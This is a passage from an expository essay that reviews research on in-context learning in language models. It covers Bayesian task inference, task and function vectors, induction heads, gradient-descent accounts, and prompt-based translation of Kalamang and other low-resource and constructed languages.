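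Examples may still teach a model something. For any one model, the scores with and without examples come from the same weights, so the gap between them measures what the examples add to the use of that model. Models of different sizes have different weights, and a gap that grows with size means that pretraining gave the larger models something extra, perhaps a larger stock of known tasks and facts, or a greater general skill at working out a rule from examples. We can't tell which from the GPT-3 gaps. Even the symbol task, where the gap grows from about 0.1 points to 59, doesn't settle the question, because the examples there may only have corrected a misleading instruction.

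Abstract labels are a better test because a model without examples could only guess. With these labels, the improvement with size does count against the idea that examples merely identify a known task, since no model can have stored a researcher's random assignment of numbers to sentiments. It counts less clearly against the idea that small models could already do the same thing weakly. When Wei and colleagues used "foo" and "bar" as labels, even small models did better than chance on sentiment and a few other tasks. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was close to chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion. So the size at which the ability seems to appear depends on the difficulty of the task.

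Abstract labels still stand for familiar categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Wei and colleagues avoided familiar categories by using an artificial task. They gave models lists of 16 random whole numbers, labelled according to whether a hidden weighted sum fell above or below a threshold, and asked for the label of a new list. The models could not have learned the rule in pretraining. The largest version of Codex, OpenAI's family of models for writing code, beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller versions beat it by no more than 9.

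That is learning from examples as Pan and colleagues define it, though it is modest. The prompt held 32 labelled lists, too few to estimate 16 weights and a threshold accurately, so even a good statistical method would make many mistakes. The evidence that only the largest model can do it is weaker. With 100 test items, a score of 59% is hard to distinguish from guessing, but also from 69%.

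## What examples do inside the network

In the label experiments, researchers infer what examples do from a model's answers, but more than one explanation often fits the same scores. Some researchers have instead worked out mathematically how an ideal predictor of text would respond to a prompt full of examples. Others have copied, removed or replaced parts of a network's internal activity while it processes such a prompt.

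### Weighing the possible tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that most documents stick to one kind of content. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the next word better if it can infer the kind of document from its opening. Xie and colleagues call the hidden feature that shapes a document its concept. A prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was" looks like fragments of biographies, so the same inference leads the model to "Polish".

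On this account, the model's prediction is a sum over all the concepts it knows:

    p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The last factor is each concept's weight, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to how common the concept was in pretraining multiplied by how probable it makes the prompt. The concepts are fixed in the model's parameters, and examples change only how much weight each one gets.

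Suppose the task a prompt calls for starts with a probability of 5%, and a single alternative has the other 95%. Each example is ten times as likely under the task as under the alternative, so it multiplies the task's odds by ten. Suppose also that the model answers correctly 90% of the time when it does the task and 10% of the time otherwise.

| Examples | Odds for the task | Probability of the task | Expected accuracy |
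|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 : 95 | 5.0% | 14.0% |
| 1 | 50 : 95 | 34.5% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 500 : 95 | 84.0% | 77.2% |
| 3 | 5,000 : 95 | 98.1% | 88.5% |
| 4 | 50,000 : 95 | 99.8% | 89.8% |

The second example adds the most, and by the fourth there is almost nothing left to gain. This is the pattern nostalgebraist expected when asking what a fiftieth sum could add. But a slower rise wouldn't refute the account. If each example were only 1.5 times as likely under the task, the model would need 17 of them to reach 98%. Nobody knows the true ratio for a real prompt, so the account fits both quick and slow gains, and the shape of the curve is weak evidence for it.

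Prompts also differ from ordinary text because the joins between examples are improbable under every concept, which can mislead the model. A biography, for instance, rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model's best guess still becomes the right one as the number of examples grows, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the joins obscure. Longer examples carry more information. The inputs carry information as well as the answers, which would help explain why small models lost so little when the labels were random.

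To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated artificial text from five concepts, each with its own probabilities for what comes next. They trained small models on 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Examples did not help when all the training documents came from one concept, because there was only one concept to infer. They also did not help when the training text contained every possible transition at random.

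The most relevant result for elicitation came from prompts built on five concepts absent from pretraining. The model could not learn these concepts from examples, although the prompts had the same form as those on which it succeeded. It could only choose among the concepts it had learned in pretraining. The test was very small, though, with only five unseen concepts. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could handle some unseen concepts if it learned general operations, such as copying or reordering, and applied them to new content.

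They also report that larger models used examples better even when smaller ones predicted the training text equally well. With 64 examples and the smallest vocabulary, a 12-layer transformer scored 81.2%, and a 16-layer one with the same loss on held-out text scored 84.7%. But the margins of error for these scores overlap, and with the largest vocabulary the 12-layer model was slightly ahead, at 98.4% to 98.1%. Going from four layers to 12 raised scores much more, but it also improved the loss.

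Real models depart from the Bayesian ideal in at least one way, which is their sensitivity to the order of examples. An ideal reader who knew that the examples were independent would ignore their order, because it carries no information. In the artificial tests, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, and Xie and colleagues note that GPT-3 is similarly sensitive. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models in place of expert estimates, describes a related objection based on the martingale property. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian reader's predictions should not drift on average as it sees more data of the kind it already predicts. *AutoElicit* cites evidence that language models violate this property, alongside other work that finds them consistent with Bayesian learning. The weighted sum is therefore better understood as approximating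 what a model does than as describing its calculations.

### A vector that replaces the examples

If examples mainly select a task, the selection should leave some trace inside the model. GPT-style models are transformers, networks that keep a vector for each token and update it layer by layer. Components called attention heads move information from one token's vector to another, and a model has dozens to thousands of them. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next word. Researchers can test what information a vector carries by copying it from the middle of one run and pasting it into another.

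In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) copied a vector from a prompt with examples into a prompt without them. They tested seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 simple tasks, such as finding a country's capital. A typical prompt listed "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green" and ended with a dummy item, "Plum →". They copied the vector at the last arrow from a middle layer. Then they gave the model a new item alone, such as "Corn →", and replaced the vector at its arrow with the copied one. The copied vector held nothing about corn because it came from a prompt ending in the dummy item, and the second prompt contained no examples.

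With the pasted vector, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with only 10 to 20% for a bare item without the vector. The vector also overrode contradictory examples. When the prompt demonstrated the past tense but the vector came from a prompt that demonstrated the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For French-to-English translation, converting the vector directly into word probabilities put "English" among the ten most likely words, although it did not appear in the prompt.

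In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues traced such a vector to particular attention heads. They first shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed a task. Then they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they added together the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect and called the sum a function vector.

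On items that each model got right with ten examples, adding the function vector to a prompt with no examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. The same change raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

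These results are good evidence of elicitation, at least for tasks like naming capitals and antonyms. A single vector taken from prompts about other countries cannot contain the capital of the country in question, so the answer must come from the weights. Todd and colleagues describe the vector as a trigger for a procedure the model already has.

Another of their experiments shows that even ten examples can leave some of a model's ability unused. They made vectors for copying the first item of a list, copying the last item and naming the capital of the first country. Adding the second and third vectors and subtracting the first gave a vector for naming the capital of the last country. GPT-J succeeded on 60% of the items with this vector and no examples, compared with 32% with ten examples. The arithmetic doesn't always work. When the task was to give the opposite of the last word, GPT-J scored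 7% with the combined vector and 25% with ten examples.

Examples may do more than point to a task the model already knows. Both teams chose tasks that pretraining text would cover, mostly with one-word answers, and Hendel and colleagues warn that harder tasks may not fit into one vector. A vector could in principle hold a rule the model has just worked out as easily as a reference to an old one, and Hendel and colleagues call the stage that produces the vector a learning algorithm. The vector is also more than a list of possible answers. When Todd and colleagues built a substitute that favoured the same top 100 words as the antonym vector, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted combination of the examples in the prompt, but says that how such vectors arise and work remains poorly understood.

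### Heads that continue a pattern

Some of what a model takes from a prompt is certainly new to it. Anthropic researchers found a simple mechanism for this in 2021 and studied it at length in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). An induction head continues repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely:

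    [A] [B] ... [A]  →  [B]

If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, two attention heads in different layers can together predict B when A appears again. The first head copies information about the preceding token into each token's vector. The second, the induction head proper, uses that information to find the B that followed the earlier A. It gives that B most of its attention and raises the probability that B comes next. This works for any A and B, including random tokens that had never occurred together before.

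In a passage from Harry Potter, a model with induction heads gets better at completing "Durs" with "leys" after the name has appeared once. It also gets worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" both times before. The heads follow patterns from earlier in the text, even when those patterns are misleading.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed suddenly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. They measured this by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Loss is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability. The difference was less than 0.15 before the window and about 0.4 afterwards, which means that the correct token was then typically about one and a half times as probable late in the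 passage as early on. The difference stayed about the same for the rest of training and was similar across model sizes.

Only one-layer models failed to show the improvement, as expected if the mechanism needs two heads in succession. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved too. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the gain from earlier text. The team did not remove heads in large models, where their evidence is only that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same time. They concede that some other change in the same period could have caused both.

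Every GPT-3 model trained on about 60 times as many tokens as it takes to reach the end of this window, so even the smallest very probably had induction heads. It still gained nothing from 64 Romanian pairs, since being able to continue a pattern is little help to a model that doesn't know the words.

Later work suggests that an abrupt gain during training can come from the formation of one small circuit. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer and proved that its weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace during training. In their experiments, just three of those dimensions accounted for the formation of an induction head. The time the head took to form grew with the square of the input length.

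*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on made-up sequences of tokens whose patterns existed only in the prompt. With their induction heads switched off, the two smaller models did no better than chance, while the largest stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. Small models can therefore learn something from a prompt in the strict sense, though here they learn which token follows which.

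### The heads behind few-shot accuracy

The measure that Olsson and colleagues used does not test tasks such as classifying complaints or naming capitals, which are very different from continuing a sequence. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors, in 12 models with 70 million to seven billion parameters. They replaced selected heads' output with an average value and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each.

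Removing the function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing the induction heads did, and the difference grew with model size. The top 2% of heads of each kind overlap by at most 15%, and not at all in seven of the models, but a strong function-vector head usually has a higher induction score than 90% of all heads. Removing the induction heads also lowered accuracy substantially, but when Yin and Steinhardt removed only those that were not also strong function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when random heads were removed. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

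The measure that Olsson and colleagues used gave nearly the reverse result, with induction heads mattering more in models above 345 million parameters. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers thus comes from their using "in-context learning" to mean two different things.

Yin and Steinhardt also examined saved copies of the Pythia models from different stages of training. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads strengthened gradually from about step 16,000 until the end. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps the model develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads formed and kept improving long afterwards. If they are right, few-shot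 ability starts abruptly but mostly grows slowly.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, went up to 34 billion parameters and looked for separate heads behind the two abilities that Pan and colleagues had distinguished. Let a be a head's output, u the vector that a model uses to score a given label, and P the operation that keeps only the part of a lying among the label vectors. They scored each head in two ways:

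    recognition score = length of P a
    learning score = average of a · (u_correct − u_wrong), divided by the recognition score

A head with a high recognition score pushes the model towards the set of labels, regardless of which is correct, while a head with a high learning score pushes it towards the correct label over the others.

On seven classification sets, the models almost always answered with one of the labels in the prompt. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced this to about 20% of the time. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but the models still mostly answered with one of the labels. Yang and colleagues then added the outputs of these heads to prompts without examples. The recognition heads' outputs raised accuracy to about the level reached with examples, and the learning heads' outputs helped less. On the task of writing a short film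 review with a given sentiment, which has no fixed list of answers, the learning heads helped much more.

The second score doesn't show where a mapping came from. A head that pushes "great film" towards "positive" may be using what the model learned in pretraining. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing "positive" and "negative" with "1" and "0", labels the model could only have matched to reviews by using the examples. Removing the learning heads did as much damage as with the original labels.

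Yang and colleagues found that removing induction heads greatly lowered accuracy, which seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt's results. They also found that induction heads mostly overlap with recognition heads, and so help a model find the set of labels. The difference between the two results may lie in the tasks. In classification, the right answer nearly always appears in the prompt, attached to another example, so a head that copies earlier labels is useful. When the task is to name a capital, the answer isn't in the prompt. The methods also differ, since Yin and Steinhardt found a small effect only when they left in place the heads that do both jobs.

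For models of up to 34 billion parameters, the internal evidence suggests that task recognition accounts for most of their few-shot accuracy on familiar tasks, with a separable contribution from the pairing of inputs and answers. None of these experiments used a model as large as the full GPT-3, and the relative importance of the heads changed with model size in the range that Yin and Steinhardt covered. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, still describes the view that examples help a model locate tasks learned in pretraining as one of several competing positions.

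### Fitting a new function from the prompt

The best evidence that a transformer can do more than recognise a task comes from models trained without any language. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and Liang (2022) trained transformers from scratch on prompts made of numbers. Each prompt listed inputs x and outputs y = w · x, where w was a hidden set of coefficients, and the model had to predict the output for a new x. On functions that were not in its training data, the model predicted outputs about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method. Results were similar when the hidden functions were decision trees or small neural networks.

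A possible explanation is that the layers of the model carry out a learning procedure on the examples. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, starts with a guess for w and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. Starting from zero, with a step of size η, the first adjustment and the prediction it yields for a new x are

    w = η Σ y_i x_i
    prediction = w · x = η Σ y_i (x_i · x)

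The prediction is a sum of the known outputs, each weighted by how closely its input resembles the new one. An attention head does a very similar calculation when it compares the current token with earlier ones and adds up their contents in proportion to the match. One layer could therefore perform one step of learning without changing the model's own weights.

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports strong evidence that attention-only transformers trained on simple regression arrive at this construction. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) also studied linear problems, and Hendel and colleagues summarise both papers as finding a procedure similar to gradient descent. The exact procedure is disputed, and *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method, which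 also uses the curvature of the error and needs fewer steps. Either way, the model works out coefficients that its training did not supply, so it learns the mapping from the prompt.

This may not apply to language models, because these transformers were trained differently. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) builds each training prompt from a new random function and penalises the model's error on the last item. This rewards the model only for learning from examples, whereas ordinary pretraining rewards it for predicting web pages, books and code. Xie and colleagues make the same distinction between models trained to learn and an ability that emerges from predicting text. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) also points out that transformers can represent a great many algorithms, and that whether training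 finds them is a separate question.

The regression results also conflict less with the Bayesian account than they first appear to. A transformer trained on linear functions has already learned that the function will be linear, and only has to find the coefficients. If those coefficients and the noise follow normal distributions, the Bayesian prediction is the same as a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients. Finding the coefficients could then count as recognising one task in an infinite family or as learning a new one. The practical difference is how wide a family the model's training has covered.

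On that view, Xie and colleagues' artificial-language models failed on new concepts because they could fit the five concepts in their training data without developing a general method, while Garg and colleagues' models needed one because every prompt used a new function. Web text falls somewhere between the two. It contains an enormous variety of tasks, but few pages list pairs that follow a rule stated nowhere else and then ask for the next answer. A language model trained on it might therefore learn unfamiliar rules from examples, but poorly, which is roughly how the largest Codex model performed on Wei and colleagues' hidden linear rule.

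## Translating Kalamang, a language with almost no text on the web

Kalamang has about a hundred native speakers, according to a count from 2000. They live in two villages on the largest of the Karas Islands, off the coast of West Papua in Indonesia. There is so little Kalamang text on the web that a language model can hardly have learned to translate it in pretraining. If a model can translate it when given the right prompt, it must have learned the words from the prompt. Kalamang is therefore a more demanding test of task learning than invented labels for film reviews or regression on lists of numbers, where a model only has to work out a few pairings or coefficients.

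Kalamang is well documented for such a small language. The linguist Eline Visser compiled a dictionary with over 3,000 definitions and wrote a 500-page grammar that includes more than 1,000 example sentences with English translations.

### One grammar book in the prompt

Tanzer and colleagues used Visser's work to build the translation test presented in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023). According to Hus and Anastasopoulos's *Back to School* (2024), each prompt contained an instruction, the sentence to translate, dictionary entries for words like those in the sentence, a few similar sentences with their translations, and excerpts from the grammar. The whole book was too long for the models Tanzer and colleagues chose, so they selected passages that shared long strings of characters with the sentence.

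They scored translations with chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference. A word with the right stem but the wrong ending earns partial credit under chrF but none under BLEU. Even a model that knows no Kalamang scores above zero, because some runs of characters match by chance.

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results for translation from English into Kalamang. Tanzer and colleagues' system scored 45.8, and a linguist who did the same task scored 57.0. In 2024 Google's Gemini team put the entire grammar into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a million tokens, and the model scored 59.1. When Shaw and colleagues repeated the experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 56.6.

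The two-point lead over the linguist is too small to mean much. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, object that the test has only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy, and that the linguist may have learned from the test sentences while translating them. Shaw and colleagues' scores for GPT-4.1 have a standard deviation of about 3 points. The rise from 45.8 to 59.1 is larger, but both the model and the amount of grammar in the prompt changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

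The effect of the prompt itself is much clearer. GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 with no Kalamang material and 58.2 with the grammar and a set of sentence pairs. A similar jump on Romanian showed that a small GPT-3 model already knew some Romanian. Prior knowledge is hard to believe as an explanation for Kalamang, but it may become more plausible with time. The dictionary is online, and Aycock and colleagues have released the text of the grammar, so newer models may have trained on both.

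### Explanations and example sentences

Gemini's score suggested that a model could read a linguist's account of a language and apply it. Aycock and colleagues doubted this, because a grammar also contains translated sentences. They split the book into its explanations, which make up more than 80% of the text, and its examples, which include word pairs as well as sentences. They gave different parts of the material to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Pro. They combined the two sets of test sentences into one of 100 and scored the output with chrF++, which also counts matching words and word pairs and so partly reflects word order.

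| Material in the prompt | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Book, explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Book, examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's sentences with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Five of the book's sentences per word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
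| Book's sentences, word list and 400 more sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

When translating into English, the model did slightly better with the examples alone than with the whole book. When translating into Kalamang, it did 3.6 points worse with the examples alone, but most of that difference disappeared when Aycock and colleagues laid the sentences out cleanly with a gloss under each word. The most efficient prompt contained five sentences for each word of the new sentence, chosen for their similarity to it. It used about 800 tokens and scored 4.5 points higher than the whole book for translation into Kalamang.

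On their own, the explanations did help, raising the model's score for translation into Kalamang from 11.0 to 22.6. Aycock and colleagues think the gain came from the Kalamang words scattered through them. For each prompt, they calculated the share of distinct words in the test sentences that also appeared in the prompt. This share predicted the scores well in both translation directions, and no prompt scored much higher than its share predicted. Prompt length did not predict the scores.

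This scoring may miss some of what a model learns from a grammar. One of Visser's sentences begins *bal se sor=at na*, "the dog ate the fish", where *bal* is dog, *sor* is fish, *na* is eat, and the ending *=at* marks the fish as the thing eaten. A translation without the ending would be ungrammatical but still share most of its characters with the reference.

Shaw and colleagues dealt with this by asking native speakers of another language, Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in and around north-eastern Nigeria. They scanned a 373-page Kanuri grammar that nobody had digitised before, so GPT-4.1 could not have trained on it. The model translated one batch of sentences with a dictionary and the whole grammar, and another with a dictionary and only the sentence pairs from the grammar. Without seeing the English, Kanuri speakers then compared each result with a native speaker's translation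 and chose the one that sounded more natural. On a scale where 100% means judges cannot tell the two apart, translations of everyday sentences scored 8.7% with the whole grammar and 15.4% with only the sentence pairs. For sentences about humanitarian aid, the scores were 6.9% and 8.8%. These differences are within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the grammar's explanations made the Kanuri more fluent.

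The same study makes the Kalamang scores look less impressive. GPT-4.1 scored only 18 to 24 chrF on the Kanuri sentences, compared with 57 or 58 on Kalamang. It scored 32.6 on simple sentences from a Kanuri language course, so the easiness of the Kalamang test probably explains much of the gap. A linguist who worked from the Kanuri grammar and dictionary did about as well as the model, and both did much worse than a native speaker.

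Hus and Anastasopoulos found one case in which the book clearly helped. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a Kalamang word list, then added sentence pairs, then the grammar book. The book raised the chrF++ score from 27.6 to 34.8 for translation into English but lowered it from 41.9 to 37.3 for translation into Kalamang. They did not separate the book's explanations from its examples, so the gain may again have come from extra vocabulary. For 12 of the 16 languages they tested, translations from English were best with words and sentences but no grammar book.

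Grammatical information can still help with tasks that depend on it. Aycock and colleagues asked Gemini to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. It did best when given both the book's examples and a summary of the language's grammatical features, but this improved on the examples alone by at most three percentage points.

### Hundreds of examples

If sentence pairs mainly supply vocabulary, adding more should keep helping long after the model can tell what the task is, because even a fiftieth pair may contain a word that the others didn't. A fiftieth addition problem, by comparison, would give the model almost no new information about how to add.

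*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) tested prompts with hundreds of examples, where earlier work had used a handful. According to *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin et al., 2026), the longer prompts brought strong gains on a range of tasks, including translation for languages with little text, and on some tasks did about as well as fine-tuning. The gains depended on the task, and the longest prompt was not always the best.

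In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) had models translate from English into ten languages that had little text in the models' training data, using up to 1,000 examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained between 3.7 and 35.6 chrF++ points, depending on the language. Even between ten examples and 1,000, the gains ranged from 2.0 to 18.1 points.

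The examples seem to have helped in different ways for different languages. With randomly chosen examples, the score for Mauritian Creole, which is close to French, rose only from 58.3 with five examples to 60.8 with 1,000, while the score for Oro, a Nigerian language, rose from 23.3 to 42.9. The model probably already knew much of what it needed for Mauritian Creole but had to take many of its Oro words from the prompt. Tamazight gained the most from a single example. The Tamazight text is written in its own script, Tifinagh, so that example may mostly have shown the model which alphabet to use, which would be closer to recognition than to learning.

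Choosing examples by relevance also helped most where the vocabulary was least familiar. Lu and colleagues used a standard search formula to find examples whose English side resembled the new sentence. With 50 examples chosen this way, the average score was 40.3, the same as with 250 random ones. Compared with 50 random examples, the score rose by 7.2 points for Oro and 0.6 for Mauritian Creole. With 1,000 examples, how they were chosen hardly mattered, since random examples covered most of the same material.

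Lu and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. For Efik, another Nigerian language, fine-tuning on all 1,012 available sentence pairs raised the score from 19.8 to 27.3. The original model scored 28.4 with 25 well-chosen pairs in its prompt. Examples still helped after fine-tuning, as the fine-tuned model scored 30.1 with 250 pairs in its prompt, although it had already trained on them.

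More text does not help indefinitely. Salim and colleagues gave two open models, with seven and eight billion parameters, prompts of up to a million tokens for Javanese and Sundanese. Scores rose by an average of about four points on the 100-point scale. They levelled off at between 16,000 and 65,000 tokens, and near the maximum length some fell below the score with no examples. Question-and-answer text written only in the target language worked about as well as at least one of the two kinds of translated sentences they tried. Since text without translations cannot directly teach which word corresponds to which, the models probably knew some Javanese and Sundanese already, and the examples partly brought it out.

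### New words and an old skill

GPT-3's developers, Brown and colleagues, had tried something like this on a tiny scale in 2020. They gave the model the definition of a made-up word and asked for a sentence that used it. They wrote the first answer themselves, for an imaginary animal called a "whatpu", and GPT-3 wrote the other five. Told that a "Burringo" is a fast car, it wrote that the speaker's father drives one to work every day, and it wrote that the speaker loves to play a "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, at home. Brown and colleagues judged every answer correct or at least plausible, and they report that they did not discard or retry any.

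The test is too small to establish much. The researchers judged its five answers themselves, didn't test smaller models for comparison, and didn't check what GPT-3 would have written without the definition. GPT-3 also took some content from the human-written example instead of the definition. It set its sentence about a vegetable called a "yalubalu" on a trip to Africa, like the example sentence about the whatpu, although the definition doesn't mention Africa.

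Still, as with "screeg", GPT-3 could only have learned each word's meaning from the prompt, and it already knew the rest. Learning one name is a much smaller achievement than learning a language, but translating Kalamang from a prompt requires something similar several thousand times.

The Kalamang results roughly separate the two parts. A program that replaced each English word with its closest dictionary match, without a language model, scored 18.9 on Aycock and colleagues' test. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 29.1 with the word list in its prompt. The ten-point difference must come from abilities the model already had, such as picking the right entry for the context or guessing how a sentence should fit together.

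Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker, open model from Meta, did worse with the same word list. Given the full list, it scored 13.6 translating into Kalamang, which is below mechanical lookup. With the book's glossed sentences it scored 20.3, against 33.7 for Gemini. Both models had all the words in their prompts, so the difference lies in how well they could use them. Few-shot performance might grow with model size partly because of this kind of skill, which models acquire in pretraining and a prompt only elicits.

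Aycock and colleagues also put the same information into a model's weights by fine-tuning NLLB, a Meta translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the sentences from the grammar. This took an hour on one graphics processor. The fine-tuned model scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt, but it did worse into English, scoring 28.6 to Gemini's 34.4. NLLB had learned to translate among some 200 languages before it saw any Kalamang. The Kalamang sentences added words to a system that could already translate, whether they went into the weights or the prompt.

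The Kalamang experiments are therefore good evidence that a model can acquire a mapping from its prompt, but weak evidence that it can acquire a new ability. The model could already translate other languages but not Kalamang, so the claim that examples merely locate a known task explains only part of the result.

### Invented languages and invented rules

Constructed languages give researchers more control over what is new to a model. In *ConlangBench* (August 2026), Jeong, Yi and colleagues collected translated sentences in 21 of them, including Esperanto, Klingon and Tolkien's Quenya. Some borrow vocabulary from natural languages, so an English speaker can guess most of the Interlingua phrase "nasce libere e equal" ("are born free and equal"). Others have invented vocabulary, like Kotava, in which a sentence with the same meaning begins "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf".

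Ten open models averaged 35.2 chrF++ points when translating into English from languages with mostly borrowed words and 14.5 from those with invented ones. Jeong and colleagues then added to the prompt the closest dictionary entry for each word of the sentence. This raised the scores of a nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open model, by 9.8 points for the invented vocabularies and 5.1 for the borrowed ones, so the entries helped more where the model had less to recognise. The gains for OLMo 2, another open model, were closer, at 8.2 and 6.2.

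These languages all existed before the test, so models may have read some of them in pretraining. Models can also score poorly for reasons other than missing vocabulary. Toki Pona has about 130 words, each with many meanings, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 52.1 when writing it but only 34.5 when translating it into English. Translating it into English required the models to work out what ambiguous sentences meant, which depends on skill rather than vocabulary.

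A team from Tencent and Fudan University released *CL-bench* in February 2026. Specialists prepared the material for the test. They invented some of it, including whole programming languages, and altered some real material, such as historical events and scientific definitions. They took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. The test has 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks. Without the documents, a model solved under 1% of the tasks, so pretraining alone was almost no help.

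With the documents, GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. Ten models averaged 17.2%, and GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5.1, solved 18.1%. These scores are from the benchmark's release, and models released since may well do better.

The low figures partly reflect strict marking. Each task has 16.6 criteria on average, and a model gets credit only if it meets all of them. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 25% of tasks with that many criteria. In one task, the documents describe software for controlling delivery drones, and a user asks for an urgent flight with a command that skips the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the documentation lists no such command. But the alternative it wrote left out the compulsory airspace request, the drone's number and the destination. It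 met two of the four criteria and so failed the task, although it had plainly learned something from the documents.

Models did best where they had to find and apply a stated rule. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks about made-up or unfamiliar regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks on new mathematical systems. In the hardest category, models had to find a law in experimental data or reason inside a simulated environment, and they solved 11.8% on average.

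This seems to reverse the Kalamang result, in which examples helped more than explanations did. The likely reason is that a model can reuse words directly from a Kalamang sentence pair, whereas it has to infer an unstated law from a table of measurements. Copying words takes much less inference, and current models are evidently much better at it.

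## Instruction-tuned small models against GPT-3

Between 2020 and 2022, three groups took language models with 0.1% to 6% as many parameters as GPT-3, trained them a little further, and beat GPT-3 on some measure. Further training changes a model's weights, so it can teach the model new abilities as well as bring out existing ones. Two of the groups counted correct answers on language tests. The third asked people which of two answers they preferred, and people can prefer an answer from a model that knows less.

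### ALBERT and 32 labelled examples

In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) tested ALBERT, a 223-million-parameter fill-in-the-blank model like BERT, on the eight language tests in SuperGLUE. Brown and colleagues had scored GPT-3 on the same tests with 32 examples in its prompt. Schick and Schütze also used 32 labelled examples per test, but they trained ALBERT on them.

Their method, pattern-exploiting training, turns each item into a sentence with a blank and assigns a word to each label. A restaurant review, for instance, gets the ending "It was ___", with "great" for a positive review and "terrible" for a negative one. If s(w) is the model's score for word w in the blank, then

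    p(label | review) = exp(s(word for that label)) / Σ exp(s(word for each label))

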